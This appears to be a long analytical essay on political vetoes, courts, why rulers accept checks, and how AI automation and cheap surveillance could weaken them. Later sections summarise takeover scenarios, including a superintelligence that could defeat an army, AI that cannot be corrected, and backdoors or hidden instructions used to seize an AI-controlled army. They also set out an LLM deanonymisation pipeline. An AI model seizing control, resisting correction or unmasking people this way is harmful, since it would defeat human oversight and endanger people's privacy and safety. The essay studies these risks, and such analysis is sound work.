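The liberum veto was useful to Russia and Prussia, which wanted to keep Poland-Lithuania weak. They could block a law in the Sejm by bribing a single deputy, whereas passing one would have required winning over almost everybody. In a chamber of 170, if each deputy independently has just a 1 percent chance of being for sale, there is an 82 percent chance that at least one is.

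Polish deputies could get around the veto by forming a confederation, a special kind of session that decided by majority. Reforms in 1764–66 also introduced majority voting on most economic and tax matters, but conservatives with foreign backing defended the veto in the Cardinal Laws of 1768. A confederated Sejm abolished it in the constitution of 3 May 1791. Two years later another confederated Sejm, under duress from Russia and Prussia, ratified the second partition of the country. The third partition ended the state in 1795.

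Many historians regard the veto as a major cause of the state's fall. The political scientist Grzegorz Ekiert argues that it weakened the monarch, produced anarchy and left the country open to invasion. Dalibor Roháč, also a political scientist, credits it with restraining kings and helping to make religious tolerance and limited government normal in Poland while religious hatred was devastating much of Europe. They could both be right, since a rule that protects people from their own king can also leave them unable to resist a foreign one.

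The veto's share of the blame for the collapse is harder to settle. Twenty-one of the failed Sejms failed for other reasons, and nobles who disliked paying for an army might have kept it small under majority rule too. *Rights to the Realm*, a study of Western political development, argues that constitutional liberalism grew out of bargains among Europe's elites that required near-unanimity among the parties. If so, requiring broad agreement among the powerful need not ruin a state. Poland's version was unusually dangerous because one deputy could destroy a whole session's work, and a foreign government could pay him to do it. It also protected only nobles, since the serfs who worked their land had no veto.

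### Vetoes that protect surveillance

The Polish veto was hard to abolish because deputies could use it to block its own abolition. Surveillance powers can become just as hard to remove. Suppose five veto players consider a new power after a terrorist attack, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of approving it. The power has a 59 percent chance of passing. Ten years later the fear has faded, and each has a 50 percent chance of voting for repeal. The repeal has only a 3 percent chance of passing. By then the power may also have staff and contractors whose jobs depend on it, so 50 percent is probably too high an estimate.

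A sunset clause ends a surveillance power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, so any of the same five veto players can now end the power by blocking renewal. If each player has an even chance of supporting renewal, the power has only a 3 percent chance of surviving. A US power to collect business records, which the government had once used to gather phone records in bulk, lapsed this way in March 2020 when Congress and the president failed to agree on renewal. The clause helps less if officials can frighten the legislature into renewing the power each time the date approaches.

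The best evidence that vetoes preserve abuses comes from research on torture. Conrad and Moore (2010), in *What Stops the Torture?*, found that a state whose agents torture in one year has a 93 percent chance of continuing in the next. At that rate, half of the states that torture today would still be doing so without a break more than nine years from now. States rarely stop while they face violent opposition. Once the violence ends, states with popular suffrage and a free press are considerably more likely to stop, but states with more veto points are less likely to. Ending torture requires a decision to supervise jailers and interrogators differently, and each veto point gives someone a chance to block that decision. Because the study concerns how torture ends, it doesn't show whether veto points make torture less likely to start.

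Deadlock can also lead a government to bypass the legislature. Germany's Weimar constitution let the president issue emergency decrees under Article 48. In 1932, with the Reichstag too divided to support a government, it passed five laws while President Paul von Hindenburg issued about sixty decrees. By the time Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, Germans were used to rule by decree. After the Reichstag fire that February, Hindenburg signed another decree suspending freedom of assembly and the privacy of letters and telephone calls. The parties' ability to block each other's bills in the Reichstag did not stop such decrees.

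### Elections compared with checks on the executive

In *State Repression and the Domestic Democratic Peace*, Davenport (2007) used data on 137 countries from 1976 to 1996 to examine which parts of democracy do most to reduce repression. According to Young's (2008) review, the book contrasts "voice" with "veto". Voice means that leaders answer to the public through mass participation and the representation of diverse groups. Veto means that other political actors can constrain the executive. Both could restrain a government, but voice had the larger effect on several measures.

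That counts against relying on veto points alone, though less clearly against individual vetoes. Davenport's "veto" covers legislatures and other elite bodies, and the data don't include citizens who hide from cameras or clerks who refuse orders.

The results are less reassuring about surveillance than about state violence, because democracy reduced violations of personal integrity, such as torture and killing, more than it reduced restrictions on civil liberties. Davenport adds in *Trumping the Domestic Democratic Peace* that democracy made lower-level repression more likely. A government that can no longer shoot demonstrators may well film them instead. But the data end in 1996, before states could do this cheaply on a large scale.

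Riots and guerrilla warfare weakened the effect of every democratic feature that Davenport tested. He also notes that voters may reward a leader who promises to repress people they see as outsiders or threats. Elections then give the leader a reason to repress, and the victims need a court or another body that can block the majority. This is the best reason to keep vetoes even if voice has a larger average effect.

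Another study casts doubt on how much democracy restrains governments once people are on the streets. Its data record whether the state responded with lethal force to individual events, including riots. According to Political Violence at Glance's *Does Democracy Constrain Rulers or Pacify Dissidents?* (2015), democracies used such force about 24 percent less often, but the difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for the dissidents' tactics and demands and for other features of the regime. Democracies may kill fewer protesters partly because their protesters behave differently. But if being able to vote makes people less likely to take up arms, adjusting for their tactics removes part of democracy's effect.

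### Rights with an organisation behind them

In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), the legal scholars Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg used data on 194 countries from 1946 to 2016 to test whether writing a right into a constitution changes how a government behaves. They compared violations before and after a country adopted a right, with a control group of similar countries that had made no such change over an 11-year period (Dyevre 2023, in *Empirical Constitutional Studies*). They also surveyed 200 constitutional experts in 100 countries and carried out case studies in five.

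Chilton and Versteeg found that the rights to form unions and political parties and the freedom of religion were associated with better treatment in practice. They found no such link for free speech, freedom of movement, the ban on torture, or the rights to education and healthcare. People exercise the first group of rights through organisations, which already have members, money and a reason to fight back. In *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, Chilton and Versteeg argue that organisations help people agree that the government has crossed a line and assure them that others will act too. Weingast's two groups of citizens had much the same difficulty agreeing on a line and trusting each other to act.

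Telling people about their rights did little to make up for the lack of an organisation. In one experiment, Chilton and Versteeg told Turkish respondents that their government's ban on Wikipedia violated the constitution's free speech clause. In another, they told Americans that torturing terrorist suspects for information violated the Bill of Rights. Neither message changed support for the policy much.

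The theory does not depend on democracy or independent courts. In Russia, religious groups defended their freedom by suing, lobbying sympathetic lawmakers, circulating petitions and running education campaigns. Even so, Chilton and Versteeg compare constitutional rights to speed bumps, because a government determined enough to repress people will eventually do so.

They did not test privacy rights, but privacy looks more like free speech than like the right to form a union. People filmed by a camera in Delhi may never meet, and they have no membership list, strike fund or officers to complain on their behalf, as a union does when the police record its meetings.

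Dyevre considers the evidence the strongest so far on whether constitutional rights work, but warns that it is still observational. Governments choose which rights to adopt, and a country whose constitution protects unions may already have had powerful ones. Adding more rights may not help either. Using cross-country data from 1946 to 2018 and a case study of Russia's 1993 constitution, Chilton and Versteeg (2025) found that protection of rights in practice was worse under new constitutions with many rights than under those with fewer. In a survey experiment during a constitutional referendum in Chile, they found that the public saw no downside to adding rights.

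### Whether independent courts reduce torture

Countries with independent courts tend to treat prisoners better, but it is hard to tell whether the courts are the reason, because a government that does not want to torture anyone also has less reason to interfere with its judges. Abouharb, Moyer and Schmidt (2013) tried to address this problem in a study of 193 countries from 1981 to 2010. They used instrumental variables, a method that relies on an outside factor that affects the courts and affects torture only through them. They found that greater judicial independence in practice improved respect for physical integrity rights, which include freedom from torture. Powell and Staton, in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation* (2009), examined the UN Convention Against Torture and likewise linked effective courts to less abuse.

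Chilton and Versteeg's *Courts' Limited Ability to Protect Constitutional Rights* (2018) examined nine constitutional rights and found, in its preferred models, that none made more difference in countries where independent judges could review laws. It also cites an earlier study of 53 countries in which independent courts did not strengthen constitutional bans on unreasonable searches, the protections most relevant to surveillance.

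These findings can both be true because the studies tested different things. In a hypothetical example, countries with independent courts average 30 cases of torture a year and other countries average 60, whether or not their constitutions forbid torture. Independent courts would then be associated with less torture, as Abouharb and his colleagues found, but a constitutional ban would make no difference, even where a judge could enforce it.

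Chilton and Versteeg suggest several reasons for the weak results. Judges may avoid confrontations they expect to lose, or mostly rule as the majority wants. Courts are also badly placed to deal with torture, which usually happens in secret and leaves the victim with little proof. The same is true of covert surveillance. Dyevre notes that the study's matching methods, which pair similar countries, rely on strong assumptions.

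### When governments attack the courts

Judges who do confront a government may lose their independence. Versteeg (2026), in *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing*, compares recent attempts to weaken courts and concludes that courts can do little to protect themselves under sustained pressure. A court can rule such a measure unlawful, but it relies on the same government to comply. In 2015, Poland's new government refused to swear in judges appointed under its predecessor and changed the number of judges the Constitutional Tribunal needed for a valid decision. When the tribunal objected, the government refused to publish the tribunal's rulings.

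On paper, Poland had several veto players, with two legislative chambers and a president who could veto bills. But the same party controlled both chambers and had put forward the president, so in Tsebelis's terms they counted as only one. In Hungary after 2010, the governing coalition held two-thirds of the seats in parliament's only chamber and could rewrite the constitution on its own. The pattern also appears in older democracies. In 2016 Republican legislatures and governors in Arizona and Georgia each added two seats to their state's highest court, and Democrats accused them of court-packing.

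Israel has a single legislative chamber and no complete written constitution, yet Versteeg finds that its courts have so far pushed back more successfully than Poland's, though the government's efforts continue. But mass protests and a general strike led Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu to pause his plans in March 2023, so the case does not show what judges could have done by themselves. It fits Davenport's finding about voice, but two countries that differ in many other ways can't establish a general rule.

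Versteeg suggests that courts may be better at preventing attacks on themselves than at surviving them, if the public and rival parties already value the courts. A party that expects to lose an election one day has a reason to want independent judges in office when it does.

Polish voters removed the governing party's majority in 2023, eight years after the attack on the tribunal began. When the new majority passed bills to reform the tribunal in 2024, President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the previous government, did not sign them but sent them for review to the tribunal itself, where judges chosen under that government still sat.

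## Why states accept checks, and why a capable one might not

Polish judges could not make the government publish their rulings, and courts almost everywhere lack the means to force a government to obey. Yet many rulers who could have ignored judges, parliaments or creditors put up with them, often because they got something in return. The realpolitik case depends on whether rulers will continue to need what they get in return.

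### Credit, taxes and soldiers

A court can make a merchant repay a loan, but it cannot make a king do so. In 1672 Charles II of England suspended payment on more than £1 million that he owed, mostly to London bankers. Lenders who expect a king to do this will charge him more interest or refuse to lend.

North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that the settlement after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 removed much of the risk of lending to the Crown. The Crown could no longer change the terms of a loan on its own, and Parliament, which represented many of the people with money to lend, controlled the taxes that paid the interest. By their figures, government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697, while the rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent in the 1730s.

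The fall in interest rates is the most disputed part of this story. Sussman and Yafeh, in a later paper also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the risk premium on British government debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688, and that rates moved with wars and political unrest. *1689 Uncovering the World New Institutionalism Created* cites the economic historian Greg Clark's finding that rates showed no break after 1688, which suggests that creditors' rights were already fairly secure. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, acknowledges such criticisms but defends 1688 as a turning point, citing other constitutional reforms.

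Interest rates alone are a poor test of whether limits helped the Crown, since England was at war with France for most of the 25 years after 1688 and would probably have paid more to borrow under any constitution. The growth of the debt is better evidence, though the wars also gave the Crown more reason to borrow. At the least, a government under new limits raised sums that the Stuart kings never had, although its loans took decades to become cheap.

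Rulers also exchanged rights for taxes and soldiers. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on why democracy spread, von Knebel (2026) reports that most of Europe's universal suffrage laws passed around the time of major wars. Leaders found it easier to raise mass armies when they extended political rights, and citizens who paid more tax for a war wanted a vote in return. Employers came to need educated workers, which made public schooling attractive to the rich as well.

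Fear of revolt may have mattered too. Earl Grey, the prime minister who gave more British men the vote in 1832, reportedly said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Von Knebel doubts that fear was the main reason, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 and still needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar al-Qaddafi. But gun ownership doesn't capture the threat from unarmed revolts, such as the one that succeeded in East Germany in 1989.

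The economist Mancur Olson argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that even a ruler who cares only about his income has reason to limit what he takes. A roving bandit takes everything, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A stationary bandit, who expects to rob the same people for years, earns more by taking a fixed share, so that they keep producing. If his share is half, he gains from spending $1 on a road whenever it raises output by more than $2. Nobody else enforces this restraint, so a ruler who expects to lose power next year may take everything.

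### Supporters and honest reports

How well a leader treats people also depends on how many of them he needs. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow distinguish the selectorate, everyone with some say in choosing the leader, from the winning coalition, the part of it whose support keeps him in office. A leader with 30 million to spend can give 100,000 each to a coalition of 300 but only 10 each to a coalition of 3 million, so courts, roads and schools become a cheaper way to keep the larger coalition's support. By this reasoning, a technology that shrinks the winning coalition is dangerous even if everybody still votes.

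Supporters also have to believe that the leader will pay them once he has won. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) models a ruler who needs captains to fight off challengers but is tempted to cheat them afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he collects 100 a year, that a challenger with 76 captains arrives every five years on average, and that everyone discounts the future at 5 percent a year. Each battle costs a captain 1. If the ruler also has 76 captains, he wins half his battles and must promise each captain 0.5 a year to make the risk worthwhile. That leaves him 62 a year, and the present value of his expected income is about 413.

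If he secretly stops paying 16 of the captains, his chance of winning a battle falls to about 41 percent, but he saves 8 a year and his position is worth about 418. Captains who can work this out will not trust him to keep paying 76 of them.

Myerson's solution is a royal court where the captains meet and talk. If cheating one captain makes them all desert, a ruler who cheats can keep the full 100 only until the next challenger arrives, which is worth 400 to him. He now does better to pay everyone, so 76 captains will fight for him. The ruler therefore gains from creating a body that can bring him down. But the court protects only the captains, and the model gives him no reason to be kind to the farmers who produce the 100.

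Checks can also bring a ruler better information. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe argued that dictators are unsure whom to pay off and whom to fear, a problem he called the dictator's dilemma. In 1958 and 1959, Chinese officials reported record harvests that did not exist, and the state went on taking grain from starving villages. A newspaper or court that could contradict the officials might have saved millions of lives. But it would also have embarrassed Mao Zedong, and a ruler who would benefit from honest reports may refuse to allow them for that reason.

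### When checks stop paying

A ruler who wants only revenue will accept checks as long as the state collects more with people's consent than it could keep without it after paying for repression. This condition is *T* > *U* − *C*, where *T* is revenue with consent, *U* is revenue without it, and *C* is the cost of repression. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Output | State takes | Repression costs | State keeps |
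|---|---|---|---|---|
| With consent | 100 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Without consent, before automation | 40 | 24 | 10 | 14 |
| Without consent, after automation | 90 | 54 | 3 | 51 |

Before automation, a state that dropped the checks would take a larger share of a much smaller economy, because people who fear confiscation work badly, hide what they earn or leave. It would be left with 14, compared with 30 under the checks. Machines do not produce less when their output is confiscated. If they raise output without checks to 90 and cut the cost of repression to 3, the state is left with 51 and is better off without checks.

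Cheaper repression alone would not cause this change. If its cost fell to 3 but output without consent stayed at 40, the state would keep 21, still less than 30. If output without consent rose to 90 and repression still cost 10, the state would keep 44. In this example, replacing workers matters more than watching them. A government with excellent surveillance that still depends on willing engineers, nurses and taxpayers has a reason to keep the checks.

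The table also keeps output with consent at 100, although a free country would automate too. At the same 30 percent tax rate, its output would have to reach 170 for the state to collect 51. So on this reasoning, whether checks survive depends on how much human cooperation still adds to output once machines can do most jobs. If it adds nothing, a ruler interested only in revenue has no reason to seek it.

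### A model with workers who can revolt

Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr make a similar argument with an economic model in *Automation and Repression* (2026). The state in the model acts for the owners of capital, and workers decide whether to revolt. A revolt succeeds if enough workers join, but anyone who joins gives up their wage. Automation reduces labour's share of income, so workers give up less by revolting and can seize more if they succeed. Individual firms ignore this danger and automate more than the owners would choose as a group if slowing automation were their only protection against revolt.

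The state can limit automation, tax income to fund public services that workers lose if they revolt, or repress workers. Redistribution becomes more expensive as automation advances, whereas repression costs a fixed fraction of output. In one of the paper's illustrations, repression costs 65 percent of output and leaves a 5 percent risk of a successful revolt. Once machines do almost all the work, redistribution takes half of the owners' income and, by the model's formulas, still leaves a 38 percent risk. For every 100 units of output, the owners can then expect about 31 if they redistribute and 33 if they repress, so they choose repression.

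The owners would share if the threat were weaker. If redistribution cut the risk of revolt to 20 percent, they could expect 40 and would have no reason to repress. In this model, a strong threat makes repression more attractive, which is awkward for people who hope that a more threatening population will win more concessions.

By the same calculation, the owners may turn against a democracy as capital accumulates. At the costs in the illustration, they would eventually support a coup if voters could tax more than about 67 percent of income. If repression cost only 20 percent of output, that threshold would fall to 24 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI may make repression cheaper, but they leave this effect out of the model. Letting firms create new jobs for people does not change the point at which the owners prefer repression.

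These conclusions assume that the state serves only the owners and that the owners act together. They also assume that there are no judges, rival parties or rich people who would rather live in a free country. The paper's historical examples are mixed. The Mexican state repressed miners who feared that machines would displace them, but US authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate miners.

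### How AI could remove the need for consent

In *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), the researcher Ben Garfinkel describes democracy as flourishing in the period between industrialisation and widespread automation. Drawing on earlier work by Acemoglu and James Robinson, he argues that landowners had good reason to fear voters, who could divide up an estate without ruining it. Factories are harder to divide, and their owners can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrialists also gained from public schools and had more to fear from strikes and urban crowds. Automation would remove these reasons for accepting democracy. It would also create a large class of people living on welfare, who might vote for radical redistribution. *When the Robots Rise*, an earlier essay in The National Interest, similarly warned that elites would turn against democracy once they no longer needed the masses for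 labour or force.

Garfinkel estimated about an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now, partly because democracy has been rare over the past five thousand years. A commenter replied that some trends that had lasted two centuries went on to last much longer, and suggested an estimate closer to 50% until someone counts how many did. The economic argument is more useful here because we can use it to identify what would have to change.

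One such change is in where governments get their money. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that a state living off taxes on AI companies would gain little by educating or employing its people. That is still far off. In 2022, all corporate taxes together made up only 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A large rise in that share, along with a fall in taxes on wages, would be an early sign that governments were depending less on workers.

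A state could stop depending on its citizens without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how officials could replace people one task at a time because software is cheaper or faster, until the state no longer relies on citizens for revenue, security or the running of its legal system. Each replacement could improve public services. Citizens might still have the vote but lose the power they had because the state needed them.

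Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the AI research group Forethought, described such a country in a December 2025 interview with Qureshi. Elections continue, but parties use biased AI systems to select the candidates, who compete by offering bigger state handouts. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Hadshar accepts that almost everybody would lose from this and so has reason to prevent it, but thinks people could fail to notice in time or settle for being richer.

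Other writers are more worried about force than revenue. The 2026 post *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes a scenario in which the head of a US defence research programme controls the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Congress can order him to hand it over, but if the AI can defeat the army, he can refuse. Democracy would then survive only if whoever controlled the AI allowed it to. The post gives two possible ways out. AI could improve slowly enough, and spread widely enough, that no new system could overpower all the older ones, or the AI itself could refuse to attack people's liberties. The post presents both as difficult, since an AI that nobody can order to attack democracy is also one that nobody can correct if its designers make a mistake.

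Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) reaches a less one-sided conclusion. Hammond thinks that liberal democracy depended on particular technological conditions, which AI will change, but not necessarily in the government's favour. Companies and individuals may adopt AI faster than public agencies, whose use of it is limited by constitutional rights. A liberal state could then become too weak to keep order. Hammond expects governments that see this happening to be tempted by totalitarian controls. A state would then drop its checks because it felt threatened, even if it still needed its people.

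### The comparison with oil

Oil states offer a partial test, because they already get much of their money from something other than their people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those exporting more oil tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil lets a government keep taxes low, buy support and pay for more repression. Oil may also bring wealth without the education and specialised jobs that help citizens organise.

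Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo got a different result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, because comparing countries with one another can make an old dictatorship that found oil look like one that oil created. They found no general tendency for greater reliance on oil or minerals to make a country less democratic, and some of their results suggested the opposite. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to hinder democracy only after governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit.

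That reply makes sense, since money that goes to a foreign company cannot free a government from depending on its taxpayers. But a finding that depends on the period studied is a weak basis for predictions about AI. Oil seems to have helped existing dictators stay in power more than it has destroyed established democracies. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had a stable democracy, functioning courts and little corruption before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person.

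Oil money does not always leave people poor under a dictator. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt spend more on welfare. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can withdraw this spending once the threat has passed, and that AI may help him end the threat.

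AI could make a government less dependent on its people than oil has, because it might replace soldiers and clerks as well as taxpayers. But AI companies, unlike oil fields, might move abroad. Von Knebel notes that owners who can move their capital limit how much a government can tax them. A state that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have to bargain with them, much as kings once bargained with lenders. This would be a check on the state, but the companies' owners would hold it.

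### Rivalry between states

A government that wants to keep its checks may fear falling behind one that drops them. Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry to push states into giving AI more control over defence, economic planning and administration. Drago and Laine say a country that taxes its AI companies to support its citizens could fall behind one that lets its companies reinvest the money.

Small delays could matter a great deal if AI makes growth accelerate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of two economies on the same accelerating path, with one a period ahead. The leading economy is about 20 times as large as the other after one period and about 150 times as large after two. If growth were steady, the ratio would stay constant. Governments that expect accelerating growth may see a six-month court case over a data centre as a threat to national security.

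But rivalry can also favour states with checks, because it makes whichever system produces more power harder to refuse. The same pressure once led rulers to grant rights in exchange for soldiers and taxes. Von Knebel cites research finding that democracies win a disproportionate share of their wars, though this may be because they are more careful about which wars they start. In the invented example, rivalry would favour checks if consent raised output above 170 and work against them otherwise.

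### The vulnerable world argument

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom gives another reason for a state to want more control. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one could be a "black ball", a technology that destroys civilisation by default. His example is an easy way to make a nuclear weapon from common materials. If anyone could make one, deterring governments would no longer be enough, because some individuals want to kill as many people as possible.

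If one person in 10 million would use such a weapon, that makes 800 among 8 billion people. A system that catches 99 percent of them still misses 8, and one that catches 99.9 percent misses about one. Bostrom concludes that protection against this kind of discovery would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", perhaps set up before anyone makes the discovery. This argument conflicts directly with individual vetoes, especially concealment.

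Bostrom treats the danger this surveillance system is meant to prevent as one reason to build it, which other reasons could outweigh. He also discusses the system's own risks, including totalitarian rule. Still, the danger could persuade people who would never accept surveillance for the government's convenience. Voters and judges might approve the system themselves, and a later government could then use it against the opposition.

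There are also possible defences other than surveillance. Better vaccines, masks and air filters could reduce the harm from an engineered virus, and governments can restrict dangerous materials without watching everybody. Bostrom could answer that these would fail against a true black ball, which by definition devastates civilisation unless someone stops its use. His argument would then depend on how likely such a ball is, which nobody knows.

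Even a state that could stop every attacker might not. Governments already pay for wasteful farm subsidies because small groups lobby for them, and the people running a global surveillance system would have their own interests too. A state worried about biological weapons has good reason to inspect laboratories and screen orders for dangerous DNA, but it can do both without reading protesters' messages.

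### A "popular and violent veto"

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, another post from 2026, links the rise of modern democracy to armies of ordinary people with guns. It suggests that robot weapons could let states fight without popular support and easily ignore mass protests. A commenter replied that no number of robots could protect mines and other resources from a truly hostile population unless the state was willing to kill or remove almost everyone. The commenter called this power to deny resources a "popular and violent veto". The state would still need at least some consent, because people living near a mine, power line or data centre can damage it.

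In the invented example, suppose sabotage cuts output without consent from 90 to 60 and raises the cost of repression from 3 to 10. The state then takes 36 and keeps 26 after paying for repression, less than the 30 it would collect by accepting the checks. Resistance that falls short of defeating the state can still make accepting the checks the better choice if it imposes high enough costs.

The commenter estimated that governments forced to fight an insurgency at home lose between 5 and 20 percent of the time, but gave no source. Another participant argued that recent wars are often about destroying an enemy's missiles and factories, which does not require occupying its cities. This is true of some wars between states, but a government fighting its own population usually wants to keep the country running, so bombing its own power stations would defeat its purpose.

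The exception for mass killing is a serious weakness in this veto. Another commenter called the state's willingness to do it a "crux parameter", meaning that the disagreement largely depends on it. A ruler who depends on human miners loses output by killing them, so replacing them with robots removes one of the reasons not to kill them. The ruler would also find it easier to fence off a few automated sites than a whole economy in which people live and work.

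There is only limited historical evidence linking weapons to democracy. One commenter pointed out that longbows, pikes and guns were challenging mounted knights between about 1200 and 1500, but democracy did not follow for centuries. Others in the discussion thought the deciding factor was whether armies depended on skilled people who could organise and make demands. Athens, for example, needed free men to row its warships. If they are right, an army that depends on many drone pilots might still have to listen to them, while one run by a few engineers might not.

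### Elites, errors and habits

An unchecked ruler still has to fear the people close to him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds fell to coups by insiders, and only about a tenth to popular uprisings. In the invented example, an unchecked ruler keeps 51, but if he has more than a 41 percent chance of losing everything, he keeps less on average than the 30 he would have with checks.

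Automation may reduce the number of insiders without getting rid of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that someone could take over an AI-controlled army through a backdoor or instructions hidden by an insider. A ruler who fears this might accept divided control of the machines, just as Myerson's ruler accepts a court. But he might divide it only among generals and company heads, which would protect ordinary citizens no better than the nobles' veto protected Poland's serfs.

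Unchecked states may also make more damaging mistakes. Von Knebel cites an estimate that GDP per person rises by about 20 percent after a country becomes a democracy, though studies disagree on whether democracies are more innovative. If checks raised output from 100 to 120 in the invented example, the state would collect 36, still well below 51. Mistakes would have to reduce output by far more than this to keep a purely self-interested ruler under the law. A famine or lost war might do that much damage, but a ruler confident in his AI advisers may not expect either.

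The assumption that rulers want only revenue and power is doubtful. Commenters on *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argued that a research agency with a powerful AI would probably hand it to the elected government, because taking over is not part of its culture. They pointed out that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, did not use it to seize power. The comparison is imperfect because Oppenheimer needed thousands of people to build the bomb and an air force to deliver it, and because nuclear weapons cannot do the work of governing, such as collecting taxes.

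Norway is better evidence that habits and institutions can restrain a government even when it has a large income that does not depend on its citizens' work. It has had such an income from oil for decades and has kept free elections and independent courts. A purely self-interested state might have used the money to free itself from voters. But Norway still relied on people to staff its police, courts and army, so its example doesn't show whether those habits would last in a state that didn't need people for these jobs.

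## How AI lowers the cost of watching a population

Watching a whole population used to take far more people than ordinary policing does. Surveillance has four stages: collecting information, linking it to a person, interpreting it, and choosing whom to act on. To find the organisers of a protest, for example, police film the crowd, put names to faces, work out who gave instructions, and decide whom to arrest. A shortage of staff at any stage limits the whole operation, however much footage the cameras produce.

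### What the Stasi could not read

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in October 1989, according to *La sécurité de l'État* (Münkel 2021), a collection published by the German Federal Archives. That was one for every 180 inhabitants, while the Soviet KGB had one for almost 600. *The Lives of Others* (Jedlitschka 2012) reports another 189,000 unofficial informants, in a population of 16.4 million. An earlier estimate, reported in DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008), was 174,000. The higher figure gives about one employee or informant for every 59 people. At the same ratios, the United States today would need roughly 1.9 million full-time staff and 3.9 million informants.

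Even the Stasi could read only a fraction of what it collected. In sealed-off post office rooms, employees opened letters with steam or machines, read them, copied some and resealed them. Museum für Kommunikation Frankfurt's *Postkontrolle* explains that they had twelve hours to do this and made the postmark illegible if they took much longer. They compared handwriting to find out who had written a suspicious letter, then questioned the writer. According to an internal Stasi paper, each reader was expected to get through about 800 letters a day, which allows 36 seconds per letter in an eight-hour shift. Münkel's volume calls this figure hardly credible.

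Monitoring telephones was harder still. By the late 1980s the Stasi could listen to at most 4,000 conversations, and it had far too few people to evaluate them. Its central card file covered six million people, including about a million West Germans, and its surviving paper records would stretch 99 kilometres.

Hiring more people had its limits too. The full-time staff grew from about 16,000 in 1956, but it hardly grew after 1983 because of a crisis in the public finances. The total also includes people who did no spying, such as passport officers and shop assistants on the housing estate where the party leaders lived.

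### Collecting more from the same cameras

AI has probably changed data collection the least, because cameras, phones and bank cards were already producing more records than anyone could examine. The United States had about 70 million surveillance cameras by 2018, according to a legal brief by employees of OpenAI and Google, quoted in the forum post *I want the deal that the US government got*. The brief supported the AI company Anthropic in a dispute with the US government over surveillance. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) cites a report in The Atlantic that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude to analyse data that could include Americans' movements, card payments and Google searches. Companies already hold most such records, so the government would not have to install anything to get them.

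AI makes each recording more useful. A camera built to read number plates can also read a bumper sticker. The essay *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* notes that a standard camera can detect a person's heartbeat from slight changes in the colour of their face. It predicts that cheap analysis will encourage more recording, since footage that nobody would have had time to watch is now worth keeping.

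### Linking records to a person

It takes little information to single somebody out. In one set of mobile phone data, four places and times were enough to distinguish 95 percent of people. Postcode, date of birth and sex would identify 87 percent of Americans. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites both results but notes that such methods needed data already arranged in tables. Someone complaining about their job on a forum under a false name was fairly safe, because an investigator would have had to read the posts and search for the writer by hand.

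Lermen and colleagues automated that search. A language model first extracts clues, such as a city, an employer or a hobby, from a person's posts. The system turns these clues into a list of numbers, so that similar people get similar lists, and finds the closest matches among the candidates. Another model compares these matches and either picks one or makes no guess. A stronger model then checks the choice and gives it a confidence score, and the attacker ignores any guess that scores below a chosen threshold.

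The researchers tested this on 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners also had accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and the system then had to find each person's Hacker News account among about 89,000. The table shows how many people each method found when 90 or 99 percent of the guesses the attacker accepted had to be right.

| Method | Found, with 90% of guesses right | Found, with 99% of guesses right |
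|---|---|---|
| Older statistical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search for similar profiles | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then comparison by reasoning models | 54.2% | 45.1% |

In another test, an AI agent searched the open web for the people behind 338 Hacker News profiles. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for most of the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

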